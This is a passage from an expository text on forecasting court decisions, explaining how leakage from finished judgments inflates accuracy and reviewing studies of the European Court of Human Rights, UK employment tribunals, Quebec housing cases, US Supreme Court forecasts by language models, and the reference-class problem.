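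A forecast uses only material from before the decision, so testing a program on later cases than those it learned from isn't enough to make its predictions forecasts. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) used a program to classify judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with an average accuracy of 75%. When they trained it on older cases and tested it on newer ones, accuracy fell to between 58 and 68%, perhaps because the law and the disputes had changed. The program still read text from finished judgments, so even the lower figures measure classification. The test of GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases, described earlier, also measured classification, because the facts the model received came from the judgments.

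### A survey of 171 papers

Medvedeva and McBride checked the data used in 171 papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting, and 7 of those worked from text. Three more papers might have qualified, but their data were private. In her doctoral thesis, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions*, Medvedeva likewise found that most available systems cannot forecast.

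The 12 suitable papers report accuracies between 56% and 79%. One program predicted outcomes from plaintiffs' claims and was right in 67% of cases. Another used complaints and was right in 61%. A program that predicted the outcomes of German tax appeals from the lower court's decision had an F1 of 0.57. Only one text-based program had an accuracy above 70%.

Leakage is not the only possible reason these figures are lower than the 98 or 99%. The papers cover different courts, and some may be harder to predict. The suitable documents also tend to be less complete than judgments. A complaint, for example, contains only the plaintiff's side, while a judgment draws on both.

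The unsuitable data are popular mainly because they are easy to get. Courts publish judgments, but they often keep the parties' filings on paper, charge for them or close them to the public. Seventy-eight of the papers concerned Chinese courts, and many researchers in China use a ready-made collection of more than two million cases, with facts taken from the judgments. Research groups compete for the best score on such a collection, but Medvedeva and McBride know of no evidence that a better score leads to better forecasts.

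This can also affect people outside research. The public website for Italian and Bulgarian tax disputes, mentioned earlier, lets users enter their own claims and returns a prediction, but its designers had neither trained nor tested the program on claims written by users. Medvedeva and McBride accept training on judgments, which might even help, as long as the test uses the information a user would have.

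### The same Strasbourg cases before and after judgment

Measuring how much the choice of document matters requires testing both kinds on the same cases. This is possible with the European Court of Human Rights because it publishes some documents before it rules. When an application passes the first checks and deserves a closer look, the Court may send the government concerned a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions to answer. In one case, the Court asked Hungary whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court calls an application at this stage a communicated case, and it often publishes the summary and questions years before the judgment.

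Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, trained programs to tell whether the Court had found at least one violation of the Convention. One version read the facts section of the final judgment, and the other read the communicated case. Both versions used the same training cases and the same test cases, and the test cases always came from a later year.

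With 540 test cases from 2019, the best program had a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the facts from the judgments. On the communicated cases, the same type of program had 0.64. It was a neural network, H-BERT, that processes a long document fact by fact. Its results for the other years were as follows:

| Year of the test cases | Macro-F1 on facts from the judgment | Macro-F1 on the communicated case |
|---|---|---|
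| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The often-quoted scores of 0.92 and 0.64 have the widest gap of the five years. In the three years before, the gap was between 0.16 and 0.18. In 2020 it disappeared because the score on the judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked whether the length, vocabulary or origin of the cases had changed but found no explanation for the fall. The forecasting scores hardly moved over the whole period.

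More advanced software didn't improve forecasting either, though it did much better on judgments. On the 2019 judgments, H-BERT scored 0.92, against 0.79 for an older method that gives a weight to each short sequence of words. On the communicated cases, the older method scored 0.65, slightly more than H-BERT. These programs are from 2021, and later language models may get more out of the same documents.

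The facts in the judgments were slightly longer than those in the communicated cases, about 2,000 words on average against 1,800, so the researchers shortened them and reran the older method. The scores stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that the ruling had affected how the Court formulated the facts. The older method also relied on longer phrases for judgments, and mostly on single words and common word pairs for communicated cases. This would be consistent with the method having learned the Court's set wording.

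But the paired test doesn't completely isolate leakage. The communicated case gives the applicant's version, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply and the Court's investigation. Some of that extra information exists before the ruling, though the public can't see it. A lawyer with both sides' filings might therefore forecast better than 0.64. The gap arises both because the judgment is written with hindsight and because the government's reply is missing from the communicated case.

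An earlier forecasting study of this court by Medvedeva and colleagues, which also used communicated cases as input, reached 75% accuracy according to Medvedeva and McBride, although the 2021 paper puts it at around 70%. The study led to JURI SAYS, the website with regular forecasts mentioned earlier. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, quotes the site's promise that the program "learns from its mistakes" every month. In the 2021 study, the older method's accuracy was 68% for the 2018 cases, 67% for 2019 and 65% for 2020.

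A simple baseline for these numbers is to answer "violation" every time. The Court found a violation in about 60% of the 2018 test cases, 58% of those from 2019 and 67% of those from 2020, so this rule would have been eight or nine percentage points less accurate than the program in the first two years and two points more accurate in 2020. Unlike this rule, the program identified some of the cases without a violation.

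The forecasts also require a document that exists only after the Court communicates an application, which it does for only about 15 to 20% of applications. A person still deciding whether to apply has no such document, but an applicant whose case has reached that stage could use a forecast to decide whether to accept a settlement.

### What remains when the giveaways are gone

Few courts publish anything like a communicated case. In the UK Employment Tribunal, for example, researchers generally can't get the claim forms or the employers' responses. Watson and colleagues therefore tried to measure leakage within the published decisions and to see the effect of removing it.

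The dataset contains 13,253 decisions covering 33,158 separate claims, since a worker can claim both unfair dismissal and unpaid wages in the same case. The claimant won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The remaining 11.7% had another result, such as an order to submit more evidence. For each claim, the programs received a very short description ("discrimination due to age") and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words or word parts long. Language models had extracted both from the decisions, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summaries.

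A language model also read the full decisions and recorded the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training, which is outcome identification in the sense above. A human expert did the same for the 1,128 test claims. For comparison, two law PhD students specializing in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same descriptions and summaries.

The best program had a macro-F1 of 0.623, and the students about 0.51. With the overall mix of results, always answering "loss" would score about 0.22. The best program was a simple one that gave weights to three-word phrases. DeepSeek, a large language model, scored 0.47 when simply asked for the outcome and 0.54 when it also saw five solved examples. (The paper states that every program beat the students, which the 0.47 contradicts.)

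The comparison with the students is less impressive than it looks. The program had been trained on 32,000 claims with known results. The students had no such training and were advised to spend about a minute and a half on each claim. They also had only a few lines of text, whereas an employment lawyer can question the client and look at the documents.

The students also marked any claim whose result they thought the text revealed. About a quarter of the claims (289 of 1,128) were marked by at least one student, even though the summaries were supposed to leave out outcomes. All but one of the programs that Watson and colleagues trained did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not detect a phrase like "judgment for claimant".

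Next, the researchers turned to the 5,000 three-word phrases that the best program used. DeepSeek sorted them and marked 200, or 4%, as likely to reveal the result. Among them were "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The program had given these phrases unusually large weights. Three experiments then tested how much they mattered:

| Experiment | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original program, all phrases | 0.623 |
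| New program that sees only the 200 marked phrases | 0.561 |
| Original program, with the 200 phrases masked in the test | 0.609 |
| Program retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |

A program given only the giveaway phrases thus outperforms the law students, so a good score on published decisions does not prove that a program has learned anything about employment law. Yet removing the same phrases lowers the original program's score by just 0.014, and retraining recovers half of that loss. The remaining score of 0.616 is hard to explain if these programs only pick up on giveaways.

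The results are compatible because different phrases can carry the same information. A decision that contains "claimant failed to" usually has other words that point towards a loss, and the program can use them if the marked phrase is removed. Some of those words will describe facts that the parties knew all along, such as that the worker filed the claim too late. Watson and colleagues take the score that remains without the marked phrases as a sign that the program is detecting legally relevant facts like this one.

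The score after the removal could also come from leakage that the list missed. To check the list, a law professor and a PhD candidate each judged 30 of the phrases without knowing how DeepSeek had marked them. They agreed with each other on 22, while DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 20 and with the professor on only 16. Some of the marked phrases may not reveal the outcome. For example, "Unauthorised deduction from", which the program associated with winning, may just be the start of the name of a common wage claim, which a worker would know before filing. Such errors make the 200 phrases seem to reveal more about outcomes than they do. Revealing phrases that DeepSeek missed have the opposite effect, because they stay in the text and keep the score higher after the removal.

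Even a perfect list of phrases to delete, such as "claimant failed to", would not solve the larger problem. The summaries would still come from the tribunal's decisions, so they would contain the facts that the tribunal accepted and thought worth mentioning, without the evidence that the judge left out. The 0.616 is therefore a cleaner classification score, and may well be higher than the same program would achieve with claim forms and responses. In Strasbourg, where the researchers could replace the whole document, the score usually fell much further. The size of the drop in the Employment Tribunal will remain unknown while the filings are closed.

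### Language models that already know the result

Replacing the judgment with earlier documents solves the problem for a program that learns only from the cases its designers give it. But a large language model is also trained on a great deal of text from the internet. If a tester in 2026 asks one to forecast a 2018 appeal over disability benefits, using only the papers filed before the ruling, its training data may already include the ruling, a news report about it, or a later decision that cites it. The model can then write a convincing legal argument for the correct result, and the tester can't easily tell whether the answer came from the argument or from memory.

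Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave this instruction to two fairly small open Qwen models and asked them to estimate the probability that the party bringing an appeal would win, in cases from the US Supreme Court and the federal appeal courts. About 2% of the statements in the models' reasoning still relied on information from after the date. The figure was zero for cases so recent that the models couldn't have read about them.

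The score in this test is 1 minus the squared error of the probability. A model that gives an 80% chance to the party that wins has an error of 0.2 and scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. On 100 cases that the two models might have seen in training, they averaged 0.757 and 0.675. On 90 newer cases, they averaged 0.707 and 0.647. A drop would be expected if memory had helped on the older cases, but this one is small, and the newer cases may have been harder. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.75, which is higher than either model's average on the newer cases.

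Leaked knowledge made hardly any difference in a related study, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026), which tested one of the same models on 100 decided Supreme Court cases. The model scored 0.815 with the instruction about the date, and 0.813 when it also had to review its own reasoning for information from after the date. The same review lowered the model's score much more when it had to rank shares by their returns during the first months of the Covid pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen. The researchers argue that legal outcomes depend mostly on precedents and statutes available well before the ruling, so the model gains little from leaked knowledge.

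That is plausible, but the review checks only what the model writes down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the model. It could still move the predicted probability toward the correct outcome even when the written reasons cite only old precedents. Memory probably also matters more for famous cases, because thousands of web pages discuss a major Supreme Court ruling while perhaps none mention a particular dispute over late rent in Montreal.

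Many legal assistants search the web before answering, which can also reveal the outcome they are meant to predict. A tester can restrict the search to pages from before a cut-off date, but websites often give unreliable dates, and their owners edit old pages. Zhang and colleagues tested date-restricted search with three language models on general forecasting questions whose answers were too recent to be in the models' training data. Weighted by influence, 17 to 19% of the reasoning that determined the forecasts still came from information published after the cut-off date, compared with under 1% without search.

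No tribunal has ruled on Roy's dispute, so the outcome can't be in a model's training data or be looked up, and her forecast would be only as good as the model's performance on new cases. Medvedeva and McBride recommend a test that matches her position, in which researchers collect pending cases, record the forecasts, and wait for the courts to decide. The test is slow, but it ensures that the case descriptions weren't written by a judge who already knew the outcome and that the outcomes weren't in the model's training data.

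## How well new cases can be forecast, and what makes it hard

JusticeBot, which guides landlords and tenants in Quebec through legal criteria, grew out of an outcome predictor that didn't work. Between autumn 2018 and summer 2019, Westermann worked on a program, later named FactorBot, that would ask tenants simple questions about their flat and predict how a judge would decide. Its predictions were barely better than making the same guess for every case, even though Westermann had about a million decisions from the Quebec housing tribunal, more than most researchers have for everyday disputes.

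### FactorBot's 149 decisions

Quebec landlords must deliver a flat in "good habitable condition" and keep it that way. The term is open-textured, with no agreed list of defects, and can cover mold, rats, noise, poor heating and weak protection against intruders. To find out how judges apply it, Westermann narrowed the tribunal's 38,286 decisions from 2017 to the 594 that cited the relevant articles. Law students read a random 202 of these, and 149 were usable.

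The students built their list of 44 factors as they read. They recorded a factor only if the judge accepted it as proved or nobody disputed it. Judges did not always say whether they considered a flat habitable, so the team used a rent reduction as a stand-in for a finding that the flat was uninhabitable.

The team then trained a random forest to predict the rent reduction from the 44 factors. They tested it by eightfold cross-validation, splitting the decisions into eight groups and testing on each group after training on the other seven. The model scored 66.5%, compared with 57.7% for always predicting a reduction.

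Westermann's thesis reports "precision" for both the random forest (66.5%) and a rule that always predicts a reduction (86 of 149 decisions). Precision equals accuracy for that rule but can differ from it for the random forest, so 66.5% may not be the share of all decisions that the random forest got right. The abstract of the original paper, *Using Factors to Predict and Analyze Landlord-Tenant Decisions* (2019), describes the results only as "similar to the baselines or slightly above".

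Even this small advantage disappeared when the team left out the decisions without any factor, probably because the tenant had proved nothing in many of those decisions. Predicting that such a tenant will get no rent reduction is easy only for someone who knows what the judge believed, and a tenant using FactorBot before the hearing would not know that.

The team also studied 39 bedbug cases in more detail. As one would expect, tenants with a heavy infestation won a rent reduction more often (all nine cases) than tenants with a medium one (14 of 23). But tenants won more often against landlords who had helped with the problem (17 of 23) than against landlords who had not (4 of 7). That pattern would have reversed if two rulings had gone the other way. A predictor trained on these cases was again not much better than always predicting a reduction.

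Westermann's explanations for the failure include the small sample and unreliable annotation. When several students read the same 14 decisions, they agreed on the exact set of factors in only six. In the bedbug cases, they agreed 45% of the time on how long the infestation had lasted. Bedbugs sometimes went away and came back, and the parties disputed the dates.

Forecasting is also hard because written decisions leave out much of what the judge saw and heard, and reducing them to 44 factors removes more detail. For example, a few spots of mold in a bathroom and mold throughout a flat both count as "mold". FactorBot also had to leave out the landlord's counterarguments, which may have decided the case, because a tenant cannot know them in advance.

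Westermann considers this loss of information the biggest problem. In the thesis, from early 2023, Westermann also argued that judges handle new situations with common sense and an idea of what the law is for, and that artificial intelligence probably could not do this. Language models have improved so much since then that this second argument is much weaker, but the argument about missing information does not depend on the software. Westermann responded by no longer predicting whether a criterion is met and instead showing users how judges had applied it.

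### Testing language models on the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court is convenient for testing newer software because the briefs and oral argument transcript are public before the ruling. Stillwell and Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the 2025 term. Some of the models' forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but the researchers concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because the Court's ordinary ideological divisions explained so many of the votes.

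A program could get a respectable-looking score at predicting Supreme Court votes without analysing any legal question. Given the side that the six conservative justices will probably favour, it could predict that all six will vote for that side and the three liberals for the other. If the Court divides along these lines, the program gets all nine votes right. If the Court rules unanimously for the side that the conservatives favour, the program still gets six votes and the winner right.

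A program can also predict most of the votes in a case correctly and still get the winner wrong, as Feldman (2026) notes in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* In a five-to-four decision, this happens if the program gets just one vote in the majority wrong. Feldman counts 495 votes in the 56 signed decisions of that term. The simplest baseline for predicting winners is to pick the party that brought the appeal, which according to Feldman has historically won at least 66% of the time.

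Language models seem to predict too much ideological conflict on the Supreme Court. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a test in which a popular model was given the briefs from the previous term. The model predicted unanimous rulings in 21% of the cases and six-to-three rulings in 42%. In fact, 42% were unanimous and, by Stiglitz's count, only nine of 54 (17%) were six to three.

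Stiglitz's own model, fine-tuned on the justices' past votes, made similar mistakes. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a law against "false" statements also covers statements that are merely misleading. The model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas, who are often unsympathetic to criminal defendants, would vote to uphold the conviction. Both voted to reverse it, perhaps because they put more weight on the wording of the statute. The model also correctly predicted only one of the six cases in which the Court unanimously upheld the lower court. It did get 90% of the decisions issued in June right, which are often the most controversial of the term but tend to follow familiar patterns.

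The model's probabilities were modestly more informative than a fixed guess. Its Brier score on cases, which is the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.16, where lower is better. Giving every case a 73% chance of reversal, the term's actual rate, would have scored about 0.20. Whenever the model was at least 75% confident of a result, that result occurred. This suggests it was underconfident in those cases, but there were too few to be sure.

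Stiglitz also breaks down the comparison with the public's predictions, which come from the website FantasySCOTUS. Converted into numbers of cases, the results by final vote were as follows:

| Final vote | Cases | Model correct | Crowd correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7–2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 6–3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 6–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The model and the crowd did not necessarily miss the same cases. But even with its extra information, the crowd did no better on the seven-to-two cases, where the model was weakest. This suggests that some cases are hard for any forecaster. Individuals can do better than the crowd. Josh Blackman, who founded the forecasting website, recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that its best players got up to 85% of cases right. These were the top scores among many players, so they probably involved some luck. Blackman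 also thinks the Court has become more predictable, since fewer votes are now in doubt.

Stronger models than the ones in these tests have since appeared. Earlier general models already did fairly well with prompting alone. In a study by Amit Haim and colleagues, cited by Stiglitz, several of them correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of the cases from the 2023 term, slightly fewer than human crowds did. Outside law, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The comparison is partly an extrapolation, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It is still a reason to expect better court forecasts from newer systems, though how much better depends on where the remaining errors come from.

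### Problems that more data and better software can reduce

Annotation is no longer the obstacle it was for FactorBot. Westermann needed 10 to 20 student volunteers and weekly sessions to annotate 149 decisions about one legal criterion. Lera and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about each of 835,190 filings and court orders. A language model could annotate all of the housing tribunal's decisions in the same way, and it would probably apply the categories more consistently than a changing group of students. But it could not recover what the decisions leave out, and the students disagreed partly because judges had not stated clearly which facts they accepted.

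Having more cases also helps. Lera and colleagues' program used more than 100,000 cases and beat its baseline by a wider margin than FactorBot did, but 39% of its forecasts were still wrong.

Old cases also become less useful as the law changes. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) measured this with 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008 to 2013), from the annexation of Crimea to the eve of the full-scale invasion (2014 to 2021), and since the invasion (2022 to 2026). The programs had to tell whether the court had granted a claim, dismissed it or granted it in part.

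A program trained on pre-war cases scored a macro-F1 of 67.2% on other pre-war cases but 46.9% on cases since the invasion. A larger version of the program fell further, from 68.2% to 41.0%. Dismissals became especially hard to recognize, probably because martial law had created new grounds for dismissal.

Outdated training explains only part of this drop, because the recent cases were harder for every program, including those trained on recent cases. The smaller program scored 60.3% on them when it was trained on cases from the same period. Outdated training therefore accounts for about 13 of the 20 points it lost, and the difficulty of the newer cases accounts for the rest. For the larger program, outdated training accounts for 18 of the 27 points lost.

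Ovcharov's programs read the facts sections of finished judgments, so these scores measure outcome classification rather than forecasting. The comparison between periods is still useful because the type of document stays the same while the law changes.

Retraining was effective. When two general-purpose programs learned from the three periods in chronological order, their scores on the newest cases rose by 16.5 to 19 points, and they did not get worse at the old ones. But retraining needs new decisions, which courts take time to produce. In the spring of 2022, a program could not have learned from past cases how Ukrainian judges would apply martial law. A language model could at least have read the new rules and estimated how judges would interpret them.

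### Facts and arguments that do not exist yet

Before a hearing, nobody knows which facts the court will accept, but most predictors take the facts as given. Suppose a tenant has to prove that her flat had a serious infestation, that she told the landlord, and that the landlord did nothing. If she has an 80% chance of proving each point and the chances are independent, her chance of proving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If a predictor gives her a 90% chance of winning on those facts, and failing to prove any one of them loses the case, her overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.51, or about 46%.

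A program could also try to estimate how likely the tenant is to prove her claims, perhaps by examining her photographs and her messages to the landlord. But it would also need the landlord's evidence, which she may not have, and the testimony, which does not exist until the witnesses speak.

The other side's arguments are missing for similar reasons. Marc Côté might tell the tribunal that Anne Roy accepted rent around the tenth of the month for years without complaint. If Roy does not expect this argument, she will not mention it to a predictor. The programs in Medvedeva and McBride's survey that worked from complaints or plaintiffs' claims also lacked the other side's arguments, as did the Strasbourg programs that used only the applicant's version of the facts.

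Briefs contain more information, and a court usually gets them from both sides. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues used briefs to predict judicial decisions. A brief reflects the lawyer's skill as well as the strength of the case, so a forecast based on briefs may partly depend on which side has the better lawyer. In a small dispute like Roy and Côté's over a few late payments, there may be no briefs to use.

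Stiglitz tested how much a forecast gains from information that arrives late in a case. One version of the model received the lower court's decision and both sides' briefs, and the other also received the oral argument. Of 56 cases, the version with the argument predicted 46 correctly and the version without it predicted 40. Always answering "reverse" would have been right in 41, so the model did no better than that simple rule without the oral argument. Most of the improvement came from the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court. The model predicted seven of these correctly with the argument and three without it.

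The two versions differ by only six cases, so the gap could be much smaller in another term. Stiglitz also points out that oral argument looks more valuable when added to a weak model. A model that made better use of the briefs might gain less from the argument. The benefit also varied between justices. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 70% for Justice Gorsuch but hardly changed for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

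Oral argument can also mislead forecasters. Feldman recounts that after the hearing in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about phone location data, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police keep using warrants for such data. The Court then ruled six to three that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search. The three commercial assistants in the National Law Review test had predicted a reversal, which fits the ruling better than the press report did, but none predicted a six-to-three vote.

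Some of what decides a case happens after the last public document before the ruling. A justice who leans towards upholding a decision may reconsider after learning that a close colleague wants to reverse it. Stiglitz gives this as one reason the Court is hard to predict. A forecasting model has no access to that conversation, though it can learn which justices tend to vote together.

### Why uncertain disputes are more likely to reach a judge

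In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes courts decide are unusually uncertain, because the parties settle most of the others. In the earlier settlement example, with a $10,000 claim and combined trial costs of $3,000, the two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff rates the claim's chance of success more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does.

Such a large disagreement is unlikely when one side has a clear advantage. If the plaintiff thinks there is a 95% chance that the plaintiff will win and the defendant thinks it is 85%, they settle. When the evidence could support either side, the plaintiff may think the chance is 70% while the defendant thinks it is 35%, and they go to trial. Priest and Klein concluded that under certain conditions plaintiffs should win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard.

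If people with obvious claims are paid without a hearing, their cases never appear in the data, and researchers who test predictors on decided cases are testing them on the hardest disputes. A low score would then not show that the law is unpredictable for people with clearer claims.

Most earlier studies tested the theory by counting how often plaintiffs won, which is weak evidence because a 50% win rate could also come from a mix of certain winners and certain losers. Stiglitz used the model's probabilities instead. For the 2024 term, the probabilities clustered a little above 50%, with an average of 65%, and very few cases looked hopeless for either side. An average above 50% is plausible for this court because the justices choose their own cases and tend to pick decisions they think are wrong.

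Stiglitz considers this broad support for Priest and Klein. But a forecaster who knows little about a group of cases will also give most of them a probability near the average, and can still be well calibrated. The theory concerns the probabilities the lawyers had in mind when they could have settled. If the lawyers had information the model lacked, they may have been confident about the outcome of some of the cases that the model rated as uncertain.

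The theory also assumes that both sides have about the same amount at stake. This is often untrue in criminal cases, where a defendant facing prison may pursue an appeal with little chance of success. The average predicted chance of reversal was 54% in criminal procedure cases and 69% in cases about economic activity, which is consistent with this. The model correctly predicted 6 of the 10 criminal procedure cases, compared with 11 of the 12 about judicial power. This may be because the law of criminal procedure is less settled, or because defendants test every small ambiguity in it when they have so much to lose.

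Selection works differently in the housing tribunal. Roy cannot end the lease alone, so she needs a decision unless Côté agrees to leave, even if her case is overwhelming. Many one-sided disputes therefore stay in the data. This would help explain why the tribunal found serious prejudice in nearly all the decisions that Gallié and colleagues studied.

### How much depends on the judge

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tried to measure how much outcomes depend on which judge decides, using 18,937 rulings from French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law leaves judges a lot of freedom in these cases because the Civil Code lists factors they may consider, such as the child's wishes and earlier arrangements, but does not state how to weigh them.

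Zambrano trained one general program on the rulings of many judges and a set of specialist programs on the rulings of one judge each. The general program had an F1 of 82.63%. The specialists reached up to 92.85%, although the general program was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The specialists did not work well on other judges' cases. Zambrano takes this as evidence that judges have stable personal patterns, so the same case could end differently before another judge.

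The 92.85% is the best result among many specialists, so it is likely to be partly luck. Some judges may also be easy to predict because their rulings are one-sided. The child was placed with the mother in 67% of all rulings, and a program for a judge who almost always does this needs to learn very little. The families may differ as well. Children went to live with the father in 16% of the rulings in Paris and 30% in Agen, a town in the south-west, which could reflect differences in the disputes as much as in the judges. Finally, the facts came from the rulings themselves, so a specialist may partly have learned how one judge selects facts to justify a decision.

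Lera and colleagues found that the records of individual judges added little to their forecasts of US civil cases. The two results can both be right, because a judge's habits probably matter more in custody cases, where the law doesn't say how much weight to give each factor, than in a broad mix of civil disputes, many of which settle.

People can also react to things that have no legal weight. In the *Judge AI* experiment, a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the human judges but not the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A newer model told to forecast the judge's decision might account for sympathy, but it would need to know how the defendant will come across in court.

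Software can learn a judge's habits only if it has the judge's name and enough past rulings. Parties do not always know in advance who will hear their case, and courts control when they find out. Stiglitz notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began announcing its panels of judges earlier, which makes forecasting easier, and that courts could return to later announcements if they wanted less prediction. Privacy law can also restrict the use of judges' names. Zambrano had to replace them with pseudonyms to comply with the French rules.

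### Bounded and open areas of law

Most factor-based predictors with good results, such as those for employee status or notice periods, address bounded questions. Westermann thinks this is an important reason for their success. If judges are expected to discuss the same points in each case, their decisions are likely to record most of the facts that mattered, and each factor appears often enough for a program to learn its effect.

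Whether a home is in "good habitable condition" is an open question by comparison. Bedbugs appeared in 41 of FactorBot's 149 decisions, but only because the team had added extra bedbug cases. Mold appeared in 16, noise in ten and parking problems in five. More than half of the 44 factors appeared in five decisions or fewer. Using more of the tribunal's decisions would help with rare defects like these, but if no judge had dealt with a tenant's problem before, a program would still have to reason from the purpose of the rule.

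Unexpected cases arise even in narrow areas of law. Dahan and colleagues found that their predictor for notice periods could not capture certain exceptional situations, and the designers of Split-Up, a program for dividing property after a divorce, ran into a similar problem. A list of considerations also helps less if judges weigh them differently. French custody law has such a list, and Zambrano found large differences between judges in that area.

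One part of Roy's claim should be easier to forecast than the other. Whether Côté was "frequently late" depends mostly on the number and length of the delays, which Roy can document with bank records. A program with enough past decisions should be able to forecast that part fairly well. Serious prejudice is harder to forecast because tribunal members have accepted such different kinds of harm, so the result depends more on which harm Roy can prove and on who hears the case.

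## What a predictor's success rate says about one person's case

Suppose that Anne Roy finds a predictor that was right in 85% of its test cases, and that it forecasts the end of Marc Côté's lease. Bex and Prakken argue that, even if the test was sound, it does not follow that Roy has an 85% chance of winning. The 85% describes a group of past cases, and Roy has to make several assumptions before she can apply it to her own case.

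### From the test cases to a single case

Researchers found that the predictor's answers matched the decisions in 85% of cases. Since it forecasts termination for Roy, its success rate for termination forecasts is more useful to her. The predictor may have been right in 90% of the cases where it forecast termination, and in only 60% of those where it forecast that the tenant would stay. In that case, she should start from the 90%.

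To apply this frequency to future cases, Roy has to assume that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds and that the mix of cases will stay the same. She also has to assume that the predictor was right for good reasons. Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, imagine a program trained on many human rights cases against one state, all from a period of civil war. The program might wrongly infer that cases against that state usually succeed.

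If these assumptions hold, about 90% of future termination forecasts will be right, but Roy doesn't know whether hers is one of them. To treat 90% as the chance that her forecast is right, she has to assume that nothing else she knows about her case matters.

Bex and Prakken illustrate this last step with an urn in which 80% of the balls are red and 20% are blue. Someone who knows only this and takes a ball from the top can reasonably put the chance of red at 80%. But suppose the person who filled the urn explains that the red balls went in first, then the blue ones, without any shaking. Then 80% is a bad estimate for the top ball, even though it is still the proportion of red balls in the urn. Bex and Prakken suggest 20% instead, though if the layers stayed in place the top ball must be blue. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, has a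 shorter example. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week, that figure is no guide to whether an Italian with a pasta allergy does.

Roy's dispute belongs to many groups, including cases with a termination forecast, cases where the tenant owes nothing and cases where the landlord had to borrow. Landlords may have won 90% of the cases with a termination forecast and 60% of those where the tenant owes nothing. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem. Choosing the narrowest possible group doesn't solve it. As Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, a group defined by everything known about a person has too few members for a reliable estimate. Roy's group would contain only her own dispute, which is still undecided.

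### How a correct success rate can lead to the wrong choice

In another invented case, a tenant claims $4,000 from her landlord for furniture that a leak ruined. Going to court would cost her $500 whether she wins or loses. The landlord offers her $2,000 to settle, and a predictor forecasts that she will win.

Half of all cases are clear, and the predictor is right in 90% of them. The other half are hard, and there it is right only 50% of the time. Its overall success rate is therefore 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. For simplicity, assume that these rates also apply when it forecasts a win for the claimant. On average, going to court is then worth her chance of winning times $4,000, minus the $500:

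| Figure she relies on | Chance of winning | Average value of going to court | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in clear cases | 90% | $3,100 | Court |
| Overall success rate | 70% | $2,300 | Court |
| Success rate in hard cases | 50% | $1,500 | Settlement |

Settling and going to court are equally good when the chance of winning is 62.5%. The overall success rate of 70% is above that point, and the rate for hard cases is below it. If the tenant's case is hard and she goes to court because of the 70% figure, she ends up $500 worse off on average than if she had settled, even though the figure is correct.

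The forecast alone doesn't show which kind of case she has, but she may be able to guess. The landlord blames her washing machine for the leak, and nobody inspected the pipes before the repair, which suggests a hard case.

Predictors also do better on some real cases than on others. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, tested programs on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The programs scored about 0.69 on a version of macro-F1 for allegations the judges decided unanimously, and about 0.54 for those where the judges disagreed. A litigant doesn't know in advance whether the judges will disagree. The second figure is less certain because only 112 of the 1,575 allegations had a split vote. The programs also read facts from finished judgments, so this was outcome classification.

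### Why litigants are in a different position from judges

Bex and Prakken limit their conclusion to judges. They were responding to the idea that a good predictor identifies the normal decision in a case, so a judge needs special circumstances to depart from it. In his talk, Prakken recalls a Dutch judge who expected in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain such departures. Bex and Prakken answer that the predicted decision is the normal one only in clear cases. A judge has to study a case to find out whether it is clear, and then no longer needs the prediction. Judges must also give legal reasons for their decisions, and a predictor's success rate is not a legal reason.

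The tenant doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone, but she needs some estimate of her chances to choose sensibly between $2,000 and an uncertain $4,000. In their 2020 article, Bex and Prakken accept that imperfect predictions can help people decide whether to sue or settle. A company that is often in court can benefit from a predictor that is only slightly more accurate than the employee who would otherwise make the estimate.

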